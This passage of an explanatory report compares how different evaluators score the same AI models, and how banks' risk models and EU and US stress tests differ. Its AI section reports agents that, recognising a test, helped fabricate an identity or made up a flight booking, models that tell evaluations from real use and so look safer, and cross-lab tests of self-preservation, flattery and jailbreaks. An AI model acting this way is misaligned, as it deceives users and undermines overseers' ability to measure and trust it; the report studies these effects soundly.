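| | B | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| | C | 21.4% | 22.5% |

On safety, the institutes agree fairly well and rank the models in the same order. On correctness, Model B leads in Singapore and Model A leads in Korea. Both institutes rank the models in the same order on the strictest measure, fully correct and safe runs, but B leads the next model by 26 points in Singapore and 11 in Korea.

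These figures also show how much an anchor correction depends on the choice of anchor. Model B's correctness score was 7.5 points higher in Singapore than in Korea, and Model C's was 7.3 points higher, so using C as the anchor to correct B's scores would remove nearly all of the discrepancy. But Model A scored 3.3 points lower in Singapore. If the institutes used A as the anchor, they would conclude that Korea's set-up produced higher scores, and the correction would increase B's discrepancy from 7.5 points to 10.8.

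Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for unfinished runs. The institutes excluded runs that reached a limit, which Singapore set at 60 steps and Korea at 150 messages. This excluded 17 of Singapore's runs and none of Korea's. If Singapore had counted those runs as complete failures, its correctness scores would have been 88.6% for Model B and 80.7% for Model A. The gap between the institutes' scores would halve for Model B but nearly double for Model A, and the institutes would still disagree about which model was best.

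The judge probably explains little of the rest of the difference, because people who re-marked a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. A single task may matter more. In Singapore's set-up, Models A and B tied for correctness on four of the six tasks that Korea designed, but B led by almost 70 points on booking a flight. Baek and colleagues did not change one component at a time, so they cannot show whether the tools, the simulated user or something else caused the different results.

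The agreement on safety also needs careful interpretation, because a safety criterion applies only if the agent gets far enough to face the risk. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak information by email. On Korea's tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria did not apply to Model C in Korea's runs, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. The two safety scores for Model C therefore cover partly different situations.

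The two institutes' results show that competent evaluators who share scenarios, criteria and a judge can differ by 7 points on the same model. Two institutes are too few to tell whether a gap of that size is typical, because they provide only one difference per model. Running each task ten times reduces the effect of chance within each institute but doesn't add comparisons between institutes. Developers might also differ more than public institutes do, because each has reason to tune its set-up to its own model.

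### The network's advice

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. Under the guidance, evaluators who compare models should always score their outputs in the same way. The prompts and settings need not always be the same, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. How far to standardise them depends on the purpose of the test.

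The pilot shows why the distinction is useful. The fault in extracting answers on GSM8K would be an error in any comparison, whereas the three ways of prompting on SQuAD 2.0 measured slightly different things about the model.

The guidance doesn't cite the joint exercises, even in its bibliography, so their influence has to be inferred. Its advice to check AI judges against people and to run each item several times matches the experience of 2025. Its recommendations to keep full logs, record settings and use standard evaluation software fit the lessons of the pilot. Registering a test plan in advance also came up in the pilot, and the guidance's glossary calls it best practice. The advice on elicitation points instead to earlier work by the UK institute and NIST.

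Following that advice makes shared tests less precise. To avoid tuning prompts on the questions that determine the score, evaluators should set aside 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and report results only on the rest. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items for reporting. At 75% accuracy, the standard error with 125 items is 3.9 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 500. If each developer chose its own split, they would also report on different items and lose the advantage of pairing, so an organiser would have to fix the split for everyone.

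The network also recommends checking early results against published scores, including the developer's own, and investigating large discrepancies, because companies that serve a model sometimes run it in a degraded form. This would catch faults like Singapore's, but it could also make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who looks for errors only when a score disagrees with the developer's will tend to report a score close to the developer's, even if the developer's is wrong.

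The guidance leaves some questions open, such as whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice and what evaluators should prioritise when money is short. It also leaves out dedicated advice on agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Much of the trouble in the 2025 and 2026 exercises arose in these areas. According to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will pay particular attention to agents next.

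How much evaluators should publish is also unsettled. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends disclosing the model version, settings, scoring method and uncertainty so that others can repeat a test where possible. It also recommends keeping part of the test set secret to limit contamination, but says evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. An evaluator without the secret questions cannot fully repeat the test, which makes differences between evaluators harder to measure.

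### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* lists the OpenAI models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and the Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

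Anthropic and OpenAI chose different tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests. Anthropic ran them in simulated settings with some safeguards outside the model switched off, so the results concern the models more than the products customers use. OpenAI tested whether Claude models put higher-ranking instructions first, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

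VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while the general chat model GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse. Because each company used its own tests, their agreement on this broad contrast is more convincing than a small difference in either company's scores.

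In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models often declined to answer when they were uncertain. Whether that counts as good performance depends on the scoring. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong. The first model makes far fewer errors but gives only 25 correct answers, compared with 60 for the second. A developer that prefers caution and one that prefers helpfulness could rank the two models differently based on the same outputs.

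The companies did not intend a head-to-head comparison, and the design would not have supported a precise one. A developer knows which prompts, settings and tools suit its own model but has to guess for a competitor's. It may underestimate what the competitor's model can do, or mistake a fault in its own set-up for bad behaviour by the model. Because the two companies used different tests, a difference between their results could come from the tests as well as from the companies running them. To separate these two causes, both companies would have to run some of the same tests on the same models.

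### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which complicates safety tests. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two English cases in which one agent seemed aware of the simulation, and five for the other. One agent complied with a request to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. Baek and colleagues saw such awareness only in the flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open, one agent treated the situation as a demonstration and made up the reservation.

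These agents behaved worse when they recognised a test, because they treated the consequences as unreal. People usually worry that recognition will make a model behave better, but an evaluator cannot assume that it always makes a model look safer.

Newer models seem to notice more about the tests they are given. Researchers at METR examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. They reported in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait. A model that can do this can't necessarily tell a test from real use, but it could use many of the same clues for both.

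Test recognition distorts a comparison if some models recognise the test more often than others. Suppose two models would each leak private data in 20% of real cases but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 10% of the test cases, it leaks data in 18% of them. If the second recognises 60%, it leaks data in only 8% and looks more than twice as safe, although both leak equally often in real use. Adding test items would not correct this, and neither would using an anchor model, because the anchor has its own rate of recognition.

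Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to measure how often it recognises a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and some models may mention it more readily than others. The network recommends reporting such remarks alongside the scores but considers measuring unspoken recognition an open research problem.

More realistic tests may help. Baek and colleagues hid local file paths, used plausible dates and based their tools on widely used software. An evaluator could also run a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same task. If one model's behaviour changes much more between versions than another's, recognition of the test is a likely cause, although the added detail might also have made the task harder. If neither model's behaviour changes, both may have recognised both versions as tests.

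## Different banks' estimates for the same borrower

A large company usually borrows from several banks, and each bank has to judge for itself how risky the company is. Regulators can therefore compare different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, without inventing a portfolio for the banks to assess.

Banks that use internal models for credit risk estimate two main quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay in full within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the money owed that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during a downturn. Regulators combine the two in a formula that, for loans of the same length, has this form:

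capital requirement = amount owed × LGD × g(PD)

If a bank halves its LGD estimate, its capital requirement also halves. The function g rises quickly at low PDs and more slowly at higher ones, so halving the PD estimate usually cuts the requirement by less than half.

Banks' estimates for a shared borrower can eventually be checked, unlike those for a hypothetical trading position, because the borrower either defaults within the year or doesn't. One outcome can't show whether 1% or 2% was the better estimate, but thousands of outcomes can. The PD should also be the same for every lender. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that loan contracts commonly contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them. LGDs can legitimately differ, because a bank with better collateral or more skill at recovering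 debts will lose less.

### Agreement on order, disagreement on level

In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison of 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions. Its list of borrowers contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies, most of them unlikely to default. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it had lent or was otherwise exposed, so that it would report the figures it used to calculate its own capital requirements. In most cases the Committee told banks to assume an ordinary unsecured loan, which removed differences in collateral.

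The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier. The Committee ranked the borrowers by each bank's PDs and again by the median PD of all the banks, and the correlations between the two rankings were generally high. The banks agreed much less on the level of risk. If one bank gives three companies PDs of 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%, and another gives them 0.4%, 1% and 4%, the rank correlation is 1, even though the second bank's estimates are twice as high. The two banks would therefore hold different amounts of capital.

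Credit Benchmark, a company founded to sell such comparisons, objected that banks were almost certain to rank the chosen borrowers similarly, because so much public information exists about large companies. This seems right. More than half of the companies had current ratings from a major agency, ranging from very safe to speculative, so every bank could see the broad order. The Committee also left out 3 governments and 16 companies that at least one bank had classed as in default, which may have removed some of the sharpest disagreements.

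LGDs varied widely, and for many governments the middle half of the banks' estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. At the same PD, a bank with an LGD of 50% needs two and a half times as much capital as one with an LGD of 20%. Many banks applied a single LGD to almost every borrower of a given type, and that value differed from bank to bank. When supervisors visited 12 of the banks, they found that many had too few defaults among such safe borrowers to estimate losses from data. Some outliers had relied on expert judgement, and others had applied data on medium-sized companies to very large ones.

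To show how much these differences affect capital, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank had capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced each bank's risk estimates with the median ones. For 22 of the 32 banks, this capital ratio stayed between 9% and 11%, but at the extremes it moved by as much as 2 percentage points. The calculation assumes that a bank's estimates for the test borrowers are typical of all its lending to governments, banks and companies, but the test companies made up less than 10% of the average bank's corporate exposure. The Committee later noted that the extremes shrink to between 1 and 1.5 percentage points if the calculation accounts for how banks' lending is spread across levels of risk.

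In its 2016 follow-up, the Committee examined mortgages, credit cards and small-business loans. Banks in different countries rarely lend to the same borrowers of these kinds, so it compared each of 35 banks' estimates with the outcomes of that bank's own loans. Averaged across banks, actual defaults were between 87% and 97% of the predicted number, depending on the type of loan. The figure was below 50% for some banks and above 150% for others. A bank with 50% more defaults than it predicted may have a poor model, or it may have gone through a recession that its competitors abroad avoided. Few banks supplied more than five years of data, so these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

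The credit-risk part of the EBA's 2025 exercise shows that the variability of PDs declined for several types of borrower between 2015 and 2024, while the variability of LGDs stayed broadly stable, with a slight downward trend. Banks' long-run default rates explain part of the variation in PDs, so some of it reflects real differences in their borrowers. Differences in how much collateral backs the loans explain only part of the variation in LGDs.

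### Do banks with less capital report less risk?

Banks can hold less capital if they report less risk, so their estimates might differ because of incentives as well as methods. Several studies look for this in syndicated loans, in which a group of banks lends jointly to one borrower and shares the income and losses in proportion to each bank's stake.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, used a Federal Reserve survey of nine large US banks from May 2011. They kept the 659 loans for which at least two banks had supplied estimates and, apart from a few controls for the bank's role and history with the borrower, fitted this sum:

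estimate = loan effect + bank effect + error

The shared loans link the banks, so the data can separate a cautious bank from a risky loan.

For half of the pairs of banks with the same loan, the PDs were within 0.17 percentage points of each other, which is still a large gap relative to the median PD of 0.36%. But most banks were sometimes above and sometimes below their peers, so their errors partly cancel out over a whole portfolio. Only three of the other eight banks differed significantly from the median bank on average. For LGDs, seven of the eight did. The lowest bank was 13 points below the median bank and the highest was 17 points above, so with identical loans and PDs, the highest would need about twice as much capital as the lowest.

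Firestone and Rezende do not conclude that the low estimates are dishonest. Banks have little data on losses, and the rules let them differ in how they discount later repayments or treat very small debts. If a bank sincerely believes its low LGD, it should want a bigger stake in the loan. Firestone and Rezende found that an LGD one point higher went with a stake 2.6 points smaller, which fits sincere belief. However, as they acknowledge, a bank with a large stake also has more to gain from lowering its LGD, so the pattern could reflect either belief or incentive.

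Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested the incentive directly. They had quarterly reports from 15 banks on 14,870 syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan they calculated

deviation = bank's PD − median PD of the reporting banks in the syndicate

and compared the deviations with each bank's Tier 1 ratio, its core capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. When the ratio was one point lower, the bank's PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about 1 point. In their example, cutting a PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk-weighted value of a typical loan from 90% of its amount to 75%.

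Plosser and Santos then considered innocent explanations. Low PDs reduce risk-weighted assets and so raise the Tier 1 ratio, which would produce the opposite pattern. Incompetence would make estimates inaccurate but not consistently low. Some banks might tolerate more risk, but the link also appeared within individual banks over time. It was stronger for risky loans, loans that were large relative to the bank's portfolio, and loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

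Low-capital banks' PDs also explained the interest rates on their loans less well than other banks' PDs did, as though the low-capital banks had used information in pricing that they left out of their reports. Only eight banks had enough loans for this comparison, so it is suggestive at best. Plosser and Santos found no link between capital and LGDs, so the large LGD differences that Firestone and Rezende measured may have more to do with method than with a shortage of capital.

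Newer US data contradict the main result. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) studied syndicated loans from late 2014 to mid-2025. The median gap between the highest and lowest PD for the same borrower was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median PD. But banks closer to their regulatory minimum did not report lower PDs on average.

Jin and colleagues attribute more of the disagreement to models and information. They fitted a simple model to each bank's past estimates of default probabilities to see how the bank weighs facts such as a borrower's profits and debts. In the transport industry, the weight on profitability differed between banks by a factor of about four, and the weights changed little over time. Banks that had known a borrower for longer also gave it lower default probabilities.

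The two studies cover different years and measure capital pressure differently, and Jin and colleagues do not rule out bias. They note that the Federal Reserve can force a bank with systematic errors to add to its reserves or restrict its dividends, which may have made low risk estimates less attractive. The evidence therefore does not settle whether scarce capital leads banks to report lower risk on US syndicated loans.

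### The same company under two rules

The German evidence is stronger because Behn and colleagues could compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that did not. After new rules took effect in 2007, 45 German banks moved their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. The banks also reported probabilities of default (PDs) for portfolios that had not yet moved, although regulators still used fixed weights to set capital for those loans. For the same company in the same year, one bank's PD could therefore affect its capital requirement while another bank's PD did not.

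The PD estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined capital. At a typical PD, this lowers the capital requirement by roughly 12% to 18%. The comparison controls for anything that affected the company that year, and some versions also control for anything that affected all of a bank's estimates that year.

Behn and colleagues also checked the estimates against defaults from 2008 to 2012. PDs averaged 1.8% for loans under internal models and 2.6% for the banks' other loans. Yet the loans under internal models defaulted more often in every year, at rates of 2.1% to 3.0%, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. If better private information had justified the lower PDs, these borrowers should have defaulted less often. Had the banks used actual default rates instead of the reported PDs, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

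The order in which portfolios moved could have distorted the comparison, but supervisors approved the better models first, and those should have predicted defaults more accurately. Among loans already under internal models, Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company. Banks underestimated PDs most for low-risk companies, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital.

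PDs on existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved, so staff do not appear to have gone through the files lowering numbers. The problem was concentrated in new lending. By 2009, PDs for loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by 0.8 points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. Banks may have chosen models that made new borrowers look safer than they were, or lent more to companies whose risk their models happened to underestimate. Behn and colleagues describe the banks as optimising within the rules and do not allege fraud.

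Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied under-reporting in trading portfolios, which can be tested without a shared borrower. According to Plosser and Santos, they looked at how often a bank's trading losses exceeded its own reported value at risk. An honest bank should normally pass this check whatever its method, but a sudden market shock can also cause a run of such losses, so the count alone doesn't show whether a bank under-reported deliberately. Behn and colleagues cite the study as confirming their findings in a different setting.

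### Different information and different claims

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the banks aren't really assessing the same item. One bank may know the company's managers well, and another may hold collateral that the first lacks.

Differences in claims are easier to deal with. Cross-default clauses make the PD independent of the particular loan, and Plosser and Santos used estimates from before any adjustment for collateral or guarantees. The objection largely stands for LGDs, even within one syndicate, because banks differ in how much they recover from a borrower in default.

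Differences in information are harder to rule out, because they also affect which banks take part. A bank that considers a company too risky doesn't lend to it and so never appears in the comparison. Jin and colleagues found that banks with relatively pessimistic PDs were more likely to leave a syndicate within the following year. Their departure can lower the median PD even if no bank changes its estimate. The Basel Committee's rule that banks rate only borrowers to which they are exposed creates the same problem.

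Plosser and Santos tried to limit this selection by looking at banks that had just arranged a new syndicate. These banks earn fees and maintain a relationship with the company, so they have reasons to take part besides a favourable view of its risk. The link between capital and low PDs was stronger among them, which makes selection a less likely explanation. But only a comparison with later defaults, as in the German study, can show whether the banks with low estimates knew something the others didn't.

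### Bias that the spread does not reveal

When most banks share an error, the median reproduces it, as happened with the Telefónica portfolio. If every bank lowers its PDs by a quarter, comparing the banks does not reveal the change. The EBA's interquartile dispersion is a ratio, so multiplying every figure by 0.75 leaves it unchanged. Dispersion measured in percentage points would even fall. Quartiles of 1.6% and 2.4%, for example, would become 1.2% and 1.8%, narrowing the gap from 0.8 to 0.6 points. A decline in the variability of PDs, such as the EBA reports, therefore does not by itself show that the estimates have become more accurate. The method of Plosser and Santos has the same limitation, because it measures each bank against the median of its peers.

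Actual defaults can reveal a bias that all banks share, but only with a lot of data. If a bank reports a PD of 0.3% when the true PD is 0.4%, it should expect three defaults a year among 1,000 borrowers and will typically see four, a difference nobody could distinguish from bad luck. With 16,000 borrowers, it would expect 48 defaults and typically see 64. That gap would be about twice the usual chance variation if defaults were independent, but companies tend to fail together in recessions, so a reliable check needs more borrowers and several years of data. Such a check may never be possible for governments and large banks, because they rarely default.

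Banks may have the least room to lower their estimates for the borrowers that are easiest to include in a shared test. Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between banks' estimates and their capital when the borrowers were public companies, and Behn and colleagues found less under-reporting for the few German firms with agency ratings. The Basel list consisted of large, well-known borrowers because many banks had to have them in common. A bank could report ordinary figures for all of them and still understate the risk of the private companies that only it lends to.

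## Stress tests with a common scenario

In a stress test, banks face the same hypothetical recession but hold different portfolios, so their results should differ even if they all model risk in the same way. Each bank projects its own losses in the European Union, while the Federal Reserve (the Fed) projects them for every bank in the United States.

### The EU test

The EBA (2026) expects 63 banks, which make up 75% of the EU banking sector, to take part in the next EU-wide test in 2027. Under the draft rules in the EBA's *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), each bank starts from its position on 31 December 2026. European authorities write a baseline and an adverse scenario for 2027 to 2029. Each bank then estimates how many of its loans would default, how much it would lose on them, and what would happen to its trading positions, income and costs.

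These estimates give a capital ratio for each year. Suppose a bank has €15 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 15%. If the adverse scenario costs it €4 billion and raises its risk-weighted assets to €110 billion, the ratio falls to 10%.

The bank submits its figures to its supervisor, which checks the data and reviews the models behind them. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) explains that supervisors also compare the projections with those of their own "challenger" model and may adjust them before the EBA publishes the results. The 2027 test has no pass mark, but supervisors consider the results when setting capital requirements, so a bank gains from projecting low losses.

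The EBA limits how far banks can act on that incentive. Banks must assume that loans that default do not recover during the test. Net interest income, the difference between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays, cannot rise in the adverse scenario. Banks can count on no more than 80% of their recent average revenue from trading for clients. They must use the authorities' parameters for fee income and losses on government debt.

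Such limits make the results more cautious but can also hide differences between models. If one bank's model shows net interest income rising by 2% in the adverse scenario and another's shows it rising by 8%, the rule requires both banks to report no increase.

### The US test

The first US test, in 2009, resembled today's EU test. Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision at the time, describes it in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024). Nineteen banks ran the Fed's scenario through their own models. Supervisors compared the results with independent benchmarks, calculated the final losses themselves, and concluded that ten of the banks would need more capital. Congress made annual tests compulsory in 2010, and the Fed then built its own model for them.

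Today's rules apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Fed uses the same model parameters for all of them.

The largest projected fall in a bank's core capital ratio becomes its stress capital buffer, with a minimum of 2.5 percentage points. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a basic requirement of 4.5%. If the ratio is projected to fall from 12% to 8.5%, the buffer is 3.5 points and the bank needs a ratio of 8%. Planned dividends raise this requirement, and the biggest banks also face a surcharge for their importance to the financial system.

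Large banks also run tests with their own models, and the Fed has used these tests mostly to judge the banks' risk management. In 2009, supervisors found that many of the largest banks needed days to add up their exposure to a single important trading partner. For some years the Fed could block a bank's planned dividend increases because of such weaknesses, but it has since ended that review.

### Opening the official model to the public

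For years the Fed did not disclose its models, although banks could infer parts of them from the losses it published for each type of asset. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the opaque models produced volatile results, according to Hintze (2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comment on them and on its scenarios. The main worry, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, was that banks could use this knowledge to lower their capital requirements.

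In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on its models into account. Barr (2026), a Fed governor, objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the buffers were out of date and that public comment would make the tests stagnate. Barr also cast the only vote against the original proposal.

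The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Every year it will invite comment on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever costs the bank more. Two banks' results may therefore come from different shocks, which makes the results less comparable but gives banks less to gain from preparing for one particular shock.

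From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. If a bank's results in three successive years are a, b and c, the average moves from (a + b)/2 to (b + c)/2, a change of (c − a)/2. Averaging alone would roughly halve the yearly swings, which fits the Fed's estimate that its changes will cut them by about 50%. But if a bank suddenly deteriorates, only half the effect will show up in its buffer in the first year.

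Publishing a scenario early could also let banks sell the assets that would lose the most value under it before the test's start date. In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), staff suggested moving that date from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed published its draft scenarios for 2026 in October. With the earlier start date, banks would see a draft published in October too late to change the positions being tested.

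### What each test holds constant

| | EU-wide test | Fed's test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Set by the authorities | Set by the Fed |
| Loans and other positions | Each bank's own, held constant | Each bank's own, constant in total size |
| Models that project losses | Each bank's own | The Fed's, with the same parameters for all |
| Who can change those models between tests | Each bank, subject to review | The Fed, after public comment on material changes |

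The EU rules require a static balance sheet. A bank must assume that for three years it replaces every maturing loan with a similar one and keeps the same mix of business. It cannot assume that it will sell a division or raise capital after the start date.

In a real crisis a bank would probably do some of these things, so the projections are not forecasts. But without the rule, a bank could improve its ratio just by planning to lend less, and the test would compare the banks' plans as well as their risks. The early US tests allowed such plans. From 2014 the Fed assumed that balance sheets would grow slightly, partly because a recession gets worse if banks short of capital stop lending. It has since switched to assuming a constant size.

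The EU rules also freeze some of the models. For the 2027 test, banks must use the internal models that their supervisors have approved and that are in operation by 31 December 2026, with a narrow exception for banks switching between internal models and the standardised approach. But banks also need equations that turn a fall in GDP or a rise in unemployment into loan losses, and they can revise these equations between tests. The static balance sheet holds a bank's portfolio constant during a test, but the bank may measure its portfolio differently in the next one.

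### How banks' models changed between 2014 and 2016

The Fed economists Niepmann and Stebunovs studied how 50 banks used this freedom in the EU tests of 2014 and 2016. They estimated that the banks' total loan losses in the adverse scenario fell from €254 billion to €179 billion. Between the tests, the authorities changed the scenario, and the banks changed their loans and their models.

Banks do not publish the models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs had to reconstruct them. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. For each test, they fitted an equation of this form to the loss rates, separately for corporate and retail loans:

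log(loss rate / (1 − loss rate)) = a + b × F + error

F combines a country's GDP growth, unemployment and inflation into one measure of economic conditions, with the same weights for every bank. The term a is the bank's general level of losses, and b is how strongly its losses respond to F. The equations explain between 58% and 70% of the variation in loss rates, so they approximate the banks' models well but do not reproduce them exactly.

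Niepmann and Stebunovs had equations for both years, so they could apply either year's models to either year's scenario and loans. The table gives total losses in the adverse scenario, in billions of euros.

| | 2014 models | 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 scenario, 2014 loans | 254 | 387 |
| 2014 scenario, 2016 loans | 237 | 348 |
| 2016 scenario, 2014 loans | 246 | 189 |
| 2016 scenario, 2016 loans | 237 | 179 |

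In both the 2014 and 2016 stress tests, the models that banks used projected lower losses than the other year's models would have. In the 2016 test, the 2014 models would have projected €237 billion of losses, a third more than the 2016 models did. In the 2014 test, the 2016 models would have projected €387 billion instead of €254 billion.

The models' share of the €75 billion fall is harder to determine, because it depends on the order in which the loans, scenario and models are changed. If the loans change first, losses fall from €254 billion to €237 billion. The new scenario then makes no difference, and the new models cut losses to €179 billion, which is more than three-quarters of the total fall. But if the models change first, losses rise to €387 billion, and the new scenario then cuts them to €189 billion. Neither order is more correct. The effect of a model depends on the scenario,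 just as the effect of a harness can depend on the AI model.

Differences between banks are more revealing. Banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario tended to have the model changes that lowered losses most. An extra 10% of losses from the scenario was associated with model changes that cut losses by roughly 14%. The link was stronger for countries where a bank had a larger share of its loans, since a change there would improve its overall result more. Banks that relied more on internal models for their capital requirements also had larger reductions.

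On average, the model changes lowered a bank's losses by 2.8% of its core capital, or 1.7% without the part that reflected safer loans. For the ten banks with the largest reductions, the average reduction was 15%. If such a bank had a core capital ratio of 12%, the model changes would raise its ratio in the adverse scenario by nearly 2 percentage points. These figures come from the 2018 working paper, which became a journal article in 2024.

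The evidence for a link between scenario effects and model changes has a statistical weakness. Niepmann and Stebunovs calculate both using the same estimate of the losses that a bank's 2014 model would have shown in the 2016 scenario. If that estimate is too high by chance, the scenario seems to raise the bank's losses and the model change seems to lower them. Estimation errors alone could produce some of the link. The results are similar when they measure the model changes on the 2014 scenario and loans, which partly eases this concern.

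Investors' reactions provide more independent evidence. When the 2016 results came out, share prices did better at banks whose model changes had lowered projected losses more. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also tended to rise. Shareholders benefit when a bank can hold less capital, but its lenders face more risk. Investors therefore seem to have expected lower capital requirements rather than safer loans. However, the share-price result comes from only 32 banks, and the debt-insurance result is even weaker.

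A change that lowers projected losses could also improve the model. Niepmann and Stebunovs put economic data for 2013 to 2016 into the old and new models and compared the predictions with banks' actual loan losses. The new models did about as well as the old ones. However, economic conditions in those years were never as severe as in the adverse scenario, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate either set of models would be in a crisis.

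The published projections also include adjustments by supervisors, so they don't show which changes the banks made on their own. Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest that banks systematically exploit the freedom to choose their models. The evidence fits that explanation, but supervisors may have asked for some of the changes.

The study also casts doubt on forecasts of later tests. Before the 2018 test, SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, used the same method to predict lower losses than in 2016. SAFE had to assume that banks had not changed their models since 2016.

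### Projections and later losses

An adverse scenario rarely comes true, so researchers usually can't compare the projected losses directly with actual ones. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, instead used banks' projections to estimate how each bank's losses respond to the economy. They then put in what had actually happened to the economy and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. Niepmann and Stebunovs later adopted this method.

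The predictions were good and helped explain how banks' share prices reacted to economic news. Across the EU as a whole, Philippon and colleagues found no bias in favour of banks of a particular size or ownership type. In some countries, though, the tests seemed to underestimate how strongly banks' losses depend on the economy.

These findings are compatible with banks changing their models strategically. A bank's projections can contain a lot of information about its risks even if the bank trims its projected losses somewhat from one test to the next. The projections may therefore be good enough to rank banks but not to decide whether a bank near a limit has enough capital.

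Accurate loss projections also do not guarantee an accurate capital ratio. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014) found in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* that projected losses corresponded well to later losses, but that the tests required too little capital. They attributed this to the regulatory risk weights used to calculate the ratio. Suppose a bank has €7 billion of capital left after the scenario and reports €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 7%. If accurate risk weights would put those assets at €140 billion, the ratio should be 5%. A bank that understates its borrowers' risk, as Behn and colleagues found German banks did, therefore looks safer than it is in a stress test, even if it projects its losses correctly.

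A bank's projection can also be compared with its supervisor's, without waiting for a recession. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2017 study by Covas, which found that US banks' projections differed persistently from the Fed's and that the differences were only partly predictable. A supervisor therefore cannot correct the banks' figures with a fixed adjustment, and the differences do not show whether the bank or the Fed is more accurate.

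### Banks' own models or one official model

A bank knows things about its loans that an official model leaves out. Suppose the official model projects a 6% loss on all office loans of a certain kind. One bank has lent against fully occupied offices and would lose 3%, while another has lent against half-empty ones and would lose 12%. The official test treats them as equally safe. The first bank could use its own model to show its loans are safer, but the second has no incentive to show its loans are riskier.

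With one official model, no bank can improve its result by choosing a favourable model. But as the office loans show, an error in a shared model can help some banks and hurt others, and so change their ranking.

Stress-test results can also depend heavily on modelling choices. Central Banking's *Stress tests vulnerable to ‘model risk’* describes a Bundesbank study in which small changes to a credit-risk model produced very large differences in results. If banks choose their models independently, some of their errors may cancel out in the total for the banking system, but the errors of an official model that all banks use do not.

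An official model can also influence how banks behave. According to studies that Niepmann and Stebunovs cite, among banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 US tests, projected losses in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other. As the results became easier to predict, the more sophisticated banks more aggressively managed the capital they held above the minimum.

A bank needs a good copy of the Fed's model to predict its capital requirement, and that copy may be more useful to it than a better model of its own risks. Publishing the official model makes copying easier. Banks might then all buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. The new rules are too recent to show whether this will happen, but the Fed had long worried about it. Tarullo quotes Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, warning in 2019 that the tests could become "a compliance exercise" if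 they did not evolve.

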